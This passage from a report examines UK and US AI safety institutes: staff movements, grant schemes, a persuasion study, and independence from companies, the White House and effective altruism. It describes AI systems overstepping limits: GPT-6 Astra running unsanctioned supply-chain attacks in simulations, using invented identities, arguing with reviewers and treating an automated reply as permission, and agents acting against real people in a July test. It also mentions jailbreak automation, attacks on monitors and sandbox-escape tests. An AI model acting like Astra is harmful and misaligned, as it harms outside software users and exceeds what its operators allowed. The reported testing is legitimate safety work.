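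The AI Security Institute does not publish how many of its staff are governance researchers, but they are probably a small minority. Fewer than 100 of the roughly 200 employees work outside the technical teams, and many of these manage operations or work on national security. Its *About* page says that policy, operations and strategy staff have experience in the prime minister's office, the security services, start-ups and large companies. It mentions academic experience only for technical staff and senior scientists. Some governance researchers, like Buhl, may count as technical staff, so the share could be larger than the list of policy posts suggests.

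Most of the eight openings the AI Security Institute listed in October 2026 were for engineers or technical researchers. The post closest to governance research, a lead for risk modelling, was in the alignment team. One month's vacancies are a small sample, but they fit the institute's emphasis on experiments.

### Where people go when they leave

The institute publishes no turnover rate, but its leadership has changed quickly. Of the five leaders on its team page in March 2025, only Summerfield and Leung were still known to be in the same posts by the middle of 2026, and Leung left hers that September. We cannot infer from this how often ordinary researchers leave, because senior people are easier for outsiders to track and may get more offers than junior staff.

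Some people who leave the institute stay in government. Ollie Ilott, its first director, moved on in 2025 and now leads the AI Taskforce in the prime minister's new office, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). His interim successor, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser, took over (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). Moves like these spread knowledge of AI through government, but the institute has to find replacements.

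Non-profits have attracted several others. Irving left in 2026, for family reasons, to return to California and start a research organisation called Resolution. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the institute's alignment team joined him as founders, and more of the team followed. Resolution aims to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first. Even $100 million is more than the institute's annual budget. Irving still advises the institute. Wallich also went to an American non-profit, the Constellation Institute, where he runs a programme for AI safety researchers.

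Moves to companies raise the most obvious concern about conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, the first vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, joined Anthropic in 2026. He then resigned as chair of a public research agency after an MP raised the possible conflict, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Clifford had been an adviser, not one of the institute's scientists, so his move is weak evidence of how many of them go to companies.

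The taskforce promised in 2023 that its appointees would follow the standard business appointment rules when they left. These rules can require former officials to get permission for a new job, wait before starting it or avoid lobbying the government. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review, requested by ministers, of how the rules apply to senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers. Many of the institute's researchers rank below the senior civil service but may know a great deal about unreleased models and secret tests.

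### Costs and benefits for universities

When a professor leaves for an institute, the university loses a teacher, and students may lose the supervisor best able to guide their research. The loss could be particularly serious in AI governance, because the field is small and a research group may depend on one or two senior people. Governance researchers who become civil servants also lose some of their freedom to criticise policy in public. Krueger regained that freedom and resumed his university work when he returned to "academia and advocacy".

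The institutes have probably taken far fewer academics than the AI companies have. The named British cases include only three professors, and at least one of them kept his university post throughout. Junior researchers may be a larger loss to universities over time. Rajkumar interrupted a doctorate, and Xander Davies, who was leading a team of testers at 25, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. Some people like them might otherwise have become academics, but many would have gone to companies, so not every junior recruit is a loss to a university.

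Returning academics can teach students how officials use evidence, which tests companies take seriously and why a sensible proposal may fail in government. They may also choose more useful research questions. But they cannot publish the secret results that influenced their views, so their colleagues have to take some of their conclusions on trust. A part-time post makes it easier to bring this experience back, because the academic never has to give up the university job.

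## How institutes and universities fund and conduct research together

Most academics who work with an institute do so from outside its staff, by winning its grants, writing papers with its scientists, or contributing to the international scientific report that it helps to produce. In Britain the grants are now probably large enough to affect what the field studies. The UK institute launched its biggest fund, the Alignment Project, with £15 million in July 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called this a meaningful addition to the field's funding.

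### The Systemic Safety Grants

The institute's first grant scheme paid for research on protecting systems that society depends on, such as hospitals, courts and financial markets, as AI spreads into them. Ministers announced it at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to the technology news site DIGIT, they chose Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to lead it within the institute. The budget started at £4 million and was due to rise to £8.5 million (Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*).

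According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, which announced the scheme's 20 awards in April 2025, the scheme attracted more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profits. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, which were then assessed by an expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group. The institute made the final choice. Outsiders could therefore screen out weak proposals, but the institute could still reject a good one it disliked.

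Each project received up to £200,000, so the 20 together cost at most £4 million. Judging by their titles and leaders, about five, or a quarter, are mainly social science or governance. They include a study by the Alan Turing Institute of how disinformation could cause disorder after a security incident, and one at Nottingham on how to investigate AI failures and learn from them. Eight are mainly technical, such as Imperial College's work on running AI models confidentially. The other seven mix the two, such as an Oxford project by a roboticist and a philosopher on how AI should handle hard choices. Another reader might classify two or three projects differently. The regulation of frontier developers, the main subject of much governance research, appears in none of the titles.

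### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. Its funding had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian governments, British public research funders, charities and investors. The announcement does not list how much each of them gave.

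The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It funded 60 projects in eight countries (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million spread over 60 projects would average £450,000. One of the larger awards went to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany. It pays for five researchers to work full-time for two years on whether models can detect when someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute (2026)). The UK institute could use the answer in its own behaviour tests.

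The institute had most of its influence at the start of the selection process. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute's "research sponsors" judged the initial short proposals, then spent about three weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel without the sponsors assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came before the independent panel's review. In-house review was probably the only quick way to judge so many short proposals, but "independent selection" describes only the last step, which cut 101 proposals to 60.

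The companies may also have influenced which applications were funded. UK AISI's *How to apply* states that each funder could score applications by its own criteria. A company could have used its own criteria to avoid paying for research that might embarrass it, although there is no evidence that any did.

Some of the people involved have several connections to the institute. Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board and is one of the expert advisers who UK AISI says will guide the project's research focus. LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. The scheme had rules on conflicts of interest, and LawZero's proposal, for an AI system that checks hypotheses instead of pursuing goals, fits the topic well. In a field this small, a funder that excluded everyone with a connection would lose many of the best applicants. It would still help if the institute published who recused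 themselves from which decisions.

Governance researchers could apply to the Alignment Project, but its scope did not favour them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Non-technical proposals were welcome if they fitted these priorities. Economists benefited most. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of rules and incentives to study how to control AI systems, including what institutions should surround them. Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University won a grant for work on trust between people and AI (TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026)). This work is social science, but closer to mathematics than to the study of laws and regulators. The institute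 has not published a split of the money by field, so the share for governance is unknown, though it is probably small.

Universities also can't count on the money continuing. In February 2026 the institute said a second round would open that summer, but it later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*). It has already run a smaller Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 for work on subjects such as cyber-attacks and misuse (UK AISI's *Grants*). A research group can finish a one-year project on grants like these, but it would struggle to plan a lectureship or a four-year doctorate around them.

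### Canada's programme

Canada gave the job of funding academics to a charity, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. The programme's directors are Catherine Régis, a law professor, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist. CIFAR planned for a scientific committee to guide the work, with members from the country's three national AI institutes and the National Research Council. The council is a federal agency, so the government is involved, but less directly than in Britain, where the institute's own staff choose which projects to fund.

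The sums are much smaller. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Two of them, which CIFAR calls Solution Networks, received C$700,000 each (Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). That leaves an average of about C$100,000 for each of the other ten.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Alignment Project | CIFAR programme in 2025 |
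|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Up to £4 million | £27 million | C$2.4 million |
| Projects | 20 | 60 | 12 |
| Typical grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million | About C$100,000, or C$700,000 for a network |
| Source of money | UK government | Governments, companies, charities and investors | Mainly the Canadian government |
| Final choice | UK institute | Selection board | CIFAR |

The two Canadian networks work on problems that the UK institute has mostly left to others. One is trying to reduce AI systems' bias against dialects, and the other is trying to protect courts from AI-generated evidence. Together they received 58% of the year's money. In February 2026 CIFAR also put C$1 million into the Alignment Project for four Canadian studies, all of them technical (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A month later it announced over C$1 million for "sociotechnical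 challenges". Canada spends far less than Britain on outside research, but a larger share of its spending seems to go to research on AI's effects on society.

### The persuasion study

Academics also work directly with the institute's scientists. UK AISI's *Blog* lists a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute which suggests that planting harmful text in a model's training data is easier than researchers had believed. A much larger collaboration produced *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* on 4 December 2025. The team measured how well chatbots change people's political opinions and what makes them more persuasive. Its members came from the institute and several universities, including Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT.

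The team ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared the results with a control group's. They used 19 models and 707 political issues, and varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much the models knew about each participant.

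Extra training for persuasion increased a model's persuasive effect by up to 51%, and different instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point on the scale. One kind of training, in which a second model picked the most persuasive of several replies, made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A policy that covered only the largest models would therefore miss some of the most persuasive ones.

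The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the team combined the most effective methods, the conversations moved opinion by about 16 points on average, but roughly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A campaign would probably move opinion less, because the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot and many voters would ignore it.

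The study needed both partners, mostly because of its size. If the team paid each participant £2 to £3, those payments alone would have totalled £150,000 to £230,000, about as much as the largest Systemic Safety grant. The institute could also supply engineers to retrain the models, while the university researchers had long experience with experiments on political opinion. A journal peer-reviewed the work, and other researchers can repeat most of it because it didn't depend on secret information or unreleased models.

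### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report involves far more academics than any single study. It summarises what scientists know about the abilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and how to manage them, but does not recommend particular policies. Bengio has chaired every edition. An interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full one in January 2025 and the latest, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026.

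More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. A core group of writers drafted it from published research, with help from specialists. A panel of advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then commented on the drafts, as did reviewers from universities, companies and civil society. The writers had the final say on the content. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. Bengio's process is quicker and makes it harder for governments to weaken findings, but they can more easily ignore a text they never approved.

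The UK institute provides the secretariat, which coordinates the contributors, organises the reviews and gets the report published. It has no authority over the findings but could still have some influence on them, because the people who run a review help decide whose comments arrive in time to be considered.

The writers record disagreements in the text by describing the competing views and the gaps in the evidence. For example, the 2026 edition explains that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those AI replaces, while others expect much lower employment and wages. It treats loss of control similarly, since experts differ widely on how likely it is. The text usually doesn't show how many of the experts hold each view, so a minister might easily mistake the opinion of a few people for that of half the field.

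### Whether funding discourages criticism

Researchers who depend on an institute's money may hesitate to criticise it. Even if nobody pressures them, they could choose a safer topic or soften a conclusion before the next funding round.

The contracts give some grounds for concern. The standard agreement for Alignment Project grants from DSIT, the science department that was then the institute's parent, lets the department stop a grant and demand the money back if any employee of the recipient "brings the Authority into disrepute". The recipient is normally the university, so on a literal reading the clause covers every lecturer there, even those not involved in the project. Either side can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 working days' notice, whereas the department's usual terms give three months. The agreement applies only to the department's own grants, and other funders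 may set different terms.

Other parts of the same agreement protect academics. Universities own the results and can spend grant money on publishing them, giving evidence to parliamentary committees and offering independent policy advice, but not on lobbying. The disrepute clause looks like general government wording, and a court might well decide that it doesn't cover honest criticism. But few universities would want to go to court to find out. The department could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that exempts research findings and academic comment.

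The rules on publication are vaguer. The institute told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funding source, and advised them to check with their research sponsor. Researchers might therefore work for weeks on an application before learning how freely they could publish.

All of this shows that the department has power over grant-holders, but nobody has publicly reported the department using that power against a critic. There also seems to be no study of whether grant-holders criticise the institute less than other researchers do. Two of the institute's better-known critics, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the York safety engineers who criticised its work on safety cases, are not among the 20 Systemic Safety award-holders. Their absence is very weak evidence that grants discourage criticism, because most organisations never received one of these grants.

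### Whether academics can check the results

Secrecy prevents academics from repeating the institute's private tests, and they rarely have access to models before release. The Alignment Project offers grantees cash, computing credits and expert advice but does not promise them access to unreleased models.

The institute has made many of its methods public. Besides Inspect, its testing software, it has released ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, and Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a long test. It has also published tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves or break out of a sealed computing environment. Academics can run these on any model available to them and look for flaws in the method. But they still have to rely on the institute's account of its private tests on models that nobody else had.

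Canada has aimed for more openness. Régis has said that the CIFAR programme's work will generally be public and open source, partly so that outsiders can scrutinise it (Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). Openness is easier for a programme that funds university research than for an institute that tests models for dangerous abilities. The UK institute could get some of the same scrutiny by letting a few security-cleared academics who hold no grants from it rerun a sample of its secret tests and publish whether they got the same results.

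## How independent the institutes are

An institute may be free to criticise AI companies but unable to contradict a minister. Even without pressure from either, its staff may all share the same assumptions about which risks matter. The UK institute has a fairly good record of publishing results that companies would dislike. The US center lost much of its independence from the White House during 2026. Critics have also accused both bodies of relying too heavily on the effective altruism movement. That charge is harder to settle because it concerns their choice of questions more than their findings.

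### The capture argument

People who distrust the institutes' relations with AI companies usually fear capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests or outlook of those it is meant to scrutinise. Nobody has to take a bribe for this to happen. Officials may simply learn which findings cause trouble and stop looking for them. The argument runs as follows:

1. An institute can test unreleased models only while companies are willing to supply them.
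2. Many of its staff come from those companies and may want to work there later.
3. Companies may see its findings before the public does, and can ask for changes.
4. The institute will therefore soften its findings.

A fair test of the conclusion is to look for published results that a company would rather have kept quiet, then check whether it continued to supply models.

Neither the UK institute nor its American counterpart can compel a company to hand over a model. But withholding one can also hurt the company. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute, the decision made international news and prompted calls for compulsory testing.

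The American center has a further reason to stay on good terms with companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. In early June 2026, OpenAI publicly called for the government to strengthen the center. That support does not necessarily mean the center is lenient. The administration had reportedly been considering compulsory clearance before release, so OpenAI had reason to support even a demanding tester as long as testing was voluntary.

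Some staff have moved between AI companies and the institutes. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung both came to the UK institute from AI companies, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the American one, later joined Anthropic. Other staff left for non-profits or went back to the intelligence services, and nobody has published figures for ordinary researchers. Experience at a company can also make someone a tougher tester, because they know where the weaknesses are likely to be. The more serious risk may be that former colleagues share an outlook, which is harder to deal with than a financial interest because an official can sell shares, as Ian Hogarth did.

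Less is known about prior review, because most of the access agreements are private. The UK institute shares its findings with developers, who need them to fix flaws. It published its October investigation of Mythos 5 on the same day Anthropic published its own, which suggests some coordination, though the two disagreed in public about why newer models had behaved better. Prior review doesn't have to corrupt the result. Financial auditors show drafts to the firms they audit so that the firms can correct factual errors. The institute could ease suspicion by publishing its rules on prior review and stating in each report what changes the company had requested.

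### The report on GPT-6 Astra

The best evidence against the argument's conclusion is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (28 September 2026). After the incident in July, the institute wanted to know whether OpenAI's new model would also attack outsiders when told only to complete a cyber evaluation. It used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole scenario, so nothing the tested model did could affect anyone real. The testers also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them.

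In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a full attack in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it was run on fewer tests. Astra typically wrote malicious code for an outside project and submitted it under invented identities. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first, and in some runs it argued against reviewers who had spotted the danger.

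Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. The only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that no human had written it.

These results were awkward for OpenAI. In its own safety overview, OpenAI wrote that its alignment evaluations showed Astra to be less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be true, since OpenAI was describing behaviour in general and the institute had examined one kind of situation. But governments set up the institutes to find problems like this one, and a customer who read only OpenAI's overview would not have learned that Astra was more than four times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to attack outsiders in this situation.

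The institute also published results that helped OpenAI. When it told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 on the ten scenarios most likely to trigger them. That drop is far too large to be chance. The institute also acknowledged that Astra might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

Still, the report doesn't completely refute the capture argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, is dated 3 September. The institute had tested Astra before its release, but the public couldn't read its findings until 25 days after the system card. The delay may be innocent, since a 32-page report takes time to write. But it means a company can publish its account of its own model first, even when the tester is honest.

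The findings also suited the institute. In July, agents in its own test had reached real people, and in its account of the incident the institute mostly blamed one Anthropic model and its own mistakes. Showing that an OpenAI model would do something similar made it look as though any tester might have had the same problem. The report is therefore good evidence that the institute was willing to embarrass OpenAI, but weaker evidence that it had no interests of its own.

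A more basic problem is that outsiders see only what the institute publishes. If it had dropped an equally damaging report at a company's request, they would probably never have heard of it. The institute could reduce this doubt by listing every model it tests and the test dates, even when it has to keep the results secret.

The institute kept its access to OpenAI's most sensitive models after the harsh report in September, which counts in its favour. In November OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards disabled. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 soon after the institute's unflattering account of Mythos 5, but probably because of the White House's request.

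There are other cases like the Astra report. The AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that it had automated a way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July it described its attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally. Its list of publications also includes several announcements of partnerships with companies, so the institute evidently cooperates with developers and criticises them at the same time. This evidence suggests that it doesn't generally soften what it publishes, but outsiders can't judge whether it publishes everything it should.

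### The US center and the White House

An institute is independent of the government of the day if it can publish results that embarrass ministers and its leaders do not lose their jobs for political reasons. The US center did badly on both criteria in 2026.

In April the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. He started on a Monday, and by Thursday the White House had pushed him out, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The sources said that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and that some senior figures had not known beforehand that he had been selected.

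A department official gave a blander account, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying the department had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Mitchell's sources said he was still going through the hiring formalities when the department chose someone else.

Burns's conflict of interest was a reasonable argument for removing him, though the administration doesn't seem to have made it publicly. He would have been testing the models of Anthropic, which he had only just left, and people who worry about industry capture object to such moves. But the government could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job. The reported reason for his removal was also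 hostility to one company, and removing a head over a political quarrel warns the next one that the same could happen to them.

The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had worked at the Office of Naval Research (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). So the administration chose someone with a scientific background rather than a political operative without one. In May, when the center signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Fall told Axios that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI.

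By then the White House was already involved in running the center. In about April, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays this from a report by the news site The Information.

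### The halt to public reports

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary early access to frontier models. In the same order, he told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

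A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The center could still test models and share the results inside government. Concern was growing at the time that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

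Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also described a clash at a higher level, between Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. An ordinary struggle over who was in charge may therefore partly explain the halt.

Criticism came from both sides of American politics. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, argued that the administration had undermined trust in its oversight of AI by gutting agencies and listening to outside interests. Ten days later Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios supporting the government's work on security but asking it to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that open findings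 help other researchers and that the center had usefully shown businesses the security flaws in Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

The security argument is reasonable for some results. For example, a report explaining how a model broke into a particular kind of power station would help attackers. The argument is much less convincing as a reason to stop all public reports on models, because an evaluator can publish a score and a general description while withholding the method. The UK institute did this for Mythos Preview in April and for the Astra models in December.

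The halt was also incomplete. On 23 July the center and the UK institute published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In October Scale AI published the chemistry test it had written with the center. One report on a Chinese model does not establish a pattern, but it fits the use Budd had in mind. If the government lets its testers publish the weaknesses of foreign models but not those of American ones, the public will get a misleading comparison, even if every published figure is accurate.

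### An acting director and a new reporting line

The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. In April, however, the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and Mitchell's report does not mention a temporary post. Both versions could be true if the department had failed to find a permanent head in time. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director. In October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, announced that Fall had joined as a vice president (CSIS, 2026).

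On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. This reason has some merit, because several agencies now had overlapping jobs and a test result is of little use if it reaches the people deciding about a model a week late.

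In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article of 8 November carried by ABC News, two former officials said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still had no permanent head, almost 16 weeks after the department had promised one within weeks. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps add to its small budget of $10 million a year.

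The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the center. It said Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks, and would keep the United States in the lead.

There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has changed a test result. The informality of the arrangement is still a problem, because without a formal reporting line Congress does not know whom to question if a report disappears. The acting director can say that the White House made the decision, and the White House can say that the center belongs to the Commerce Department.

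The leadership has also changed again. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became Trump's AI czar in October. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 November that Clayton would also run Cairncross's old office until the Senate confirmed a permanent head. If the October plan has gone ahead, some of the country's main AI testers now answer partly to its intelligence chief, who is used to keeping findings secret.

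The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, recommends in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the center carry out the administration's AI priorities and also be protected from political turnover. These aims are hard to combine because the next administration will have its own priorities. But the second recommendation suggests that even the president's allies see a drawback in rebuilding the center after every election.

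### The UK institute inside a ministry

The UK institute is no further from government on paper. It sits inside a ministry, and its vice-chair also advises the government's AI Taskforce.

| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Inside a ministry | Inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Link to the head of government | Vice-chair also advises the AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office | Staff reportedly answer informally to a White House office |
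| Head in November 2026 | Chief executive, in post since August | Acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Public reports since June 2026 | Regular, including findings on named American models | Reportedly paused, apart from joint work |

The Associated Press compares the American center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. That agency belongs to the Department of Transportation, and people still trust its crash tests, so being inside a ministry can't be what went wrong in America. Routine publication probably matters more than where a tester sits in government, because readers would notice if the results for one popular car were missing.

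British ministers have interfered with the UK institute's remit, for example by removing bias as a topic in 2025, but there is no public sign that they have blocked a finding. This is only weak evidence of independence, because the institute has not yet published anything that seriously embarrassed the British government. Most of its unwelcome findings have been unwelcome to American companies, and its warning to the prime minister in November supported a policy he had already chosen. A report that a model used in public services was unsafe would be a good test, since ministers have signed partnerships with the companies that might supply such a model.

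No law protects the institute's findings. Britain has had a law since 2007 to keep ministers from interfering with official statistics, and its chief statistician can publicly rebuke them for misusing figures. The institute's director has no comparable protection and relies on ministers' restraint, which a different government might not show.

### Effective altruism and the founding of the institutes

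Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. Many of them consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most urgent problems. An institute can be free of pressure from companies and ministers and still depend too much on such a school of thought. The sign of this would be that people with other assumptions had little chance to say that they would have tested for different risks or interpreted the same results differently.

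The criticism began before the UK institute existed. In September 2023 Politico reported that people linked to effective altruism were influencing Rishi Sunak's plans for AI, and that critics thought their fears of a distant disaster distracted from present harms. In October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, signed an open letter to Sunak about the Bletchley summit. They complained that he had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI, and said these people were more likely to lose a job or a loan because of an algorithm than to face an AI system that was out of control.

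Funding also raised some concern. Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder, was also the movement's largest funder. The institutes themselves ran on public money, so any influence had to come through the people they hired and the groups they worked with. In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST to ask how it would choose the recipients of its planned funding for outside research on AI safety. They warned that researchers in this field often cited one another's work without enough criticism from outside experts.

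In March 2024, the technology site VentureBeat reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US institute. Its anonymous sources said that staff feared for the agency's objectivity because of his links to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the distant future. They also complained that the department had rushed the appointment through without consulting them. Christiano had said in 2023 that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of AI taking over and killing many or most people. Scientists at an agency known for precise measurement could easily see that estimate as speculation.

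The Commerce Department appointed him anyway, as head of AI safety. No wave of resignations became public. The story relied on a few unnamed sources, so it is good evidence that some staff were angry, but not of how many.

### Whether there was anyone else to hire

Defenders of the early appointments reply that the relevant expertise was concentrated in this community. Christiano had helped develop the method of training language models on human judgements, which made chatbots practical. He had also founded the research centre that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. Very few people had done such a test by early 2023. The British department had almost no such experts, so it could hardly avoid recruiting from the companies and research groups where they worked.

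This reply is convincing for tests of extreme risks, but it is somewhat circular. The movement's experts were the obvious people to hire partly because the institutes had decided to study the risks the movement cared about. A government that wanted to test AI systems for discrimination would have found plenty of experts elsewhere, including at NIST itself, which had already tested facial recognition for bias. Open Philanthropy's grants had also helped create the expertise by paying people to study extreme risks when few other funders would.

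The institutes were never staffed only by effective altruists. The American leadership team included Rob Reich, who had published a critique of effective altruism in 2015. The British institute hired Christopher Summerfield and Rumman Chowdhury, who was known for her work on algorithmic bias. It has since paid the research group Epoch AI to interview researchers who disagreed about how soon AI might automate AI research. It also interviewed experts about the obstacles to AI that could do most intellectual work. Both projects suggest that the institute did not have a fixed view of the future. However, Chowdhury left the director's post within months, and we cannot tell from one or two appointments who decides what the institute tests.

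The later narrowing of the institutes' work also had little to do with effective altruism. Bias was in the UK institute's remit in 2023, when the movement's influence was supposedly at its height, and ministers later removed it. In the United States, the government that dropped fairness was openly hostile to people who warned about AI catastrophe. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic, which has long-standing ties to the movement, of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it.

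### What later results say about the early fears

The idea that an AI system might deceive people or escape its operators' control is much harder to dismiss as science fiction now than it was in 2023. In the summer of 2026, agents in the UK institute's test acted against real people, and models from several large companies broke into real systems during other tests. Most of these findings come from companies and security specialists who had no obvious reason to support effective altruism. By June 2026, even the Trump administration was worried about AI-assisted cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

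This supports the decision to set up tests for loss of control before there was much to find, but it doesn't confirm the more extreme forecasts. The July agents did no known harm, and in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the institute was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. These results can't show whether Christiano's estimate of a takeover was too high or too low, because a model can invent a few fake programmers while being far from able to seize control of a country.

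People with different assumptions can also read the Astra report differently. Someone who fears loss of control will notice that a more capable model attacked outsiders more often than its predecessor, and that it still did so in 4 of 49 runs after a plain warning. A safety engineer might notice more how much the warning helped, and conclude that many of the attacks came from vague instructions and poor containment. Both readings are sensible, but the first leads to research on what models are inclined to do, and the second to work on clearer rules and better-sealed test environments. The UK institute is now doing both, partly because its own accident forced it to.

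Critics in 2023 also claimed that attention to catastrophe would crowd out work on everyday harms. Later results about rogue agents have no bearing on this claim, because a justified fear can still take up too much of a small budget. The institute no longer studies discrimination in hiring or lending, which is the outcome these critics feared, although ministers were more responsible for it than the effective altruists were.

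## Whether the institutes should have legal powers

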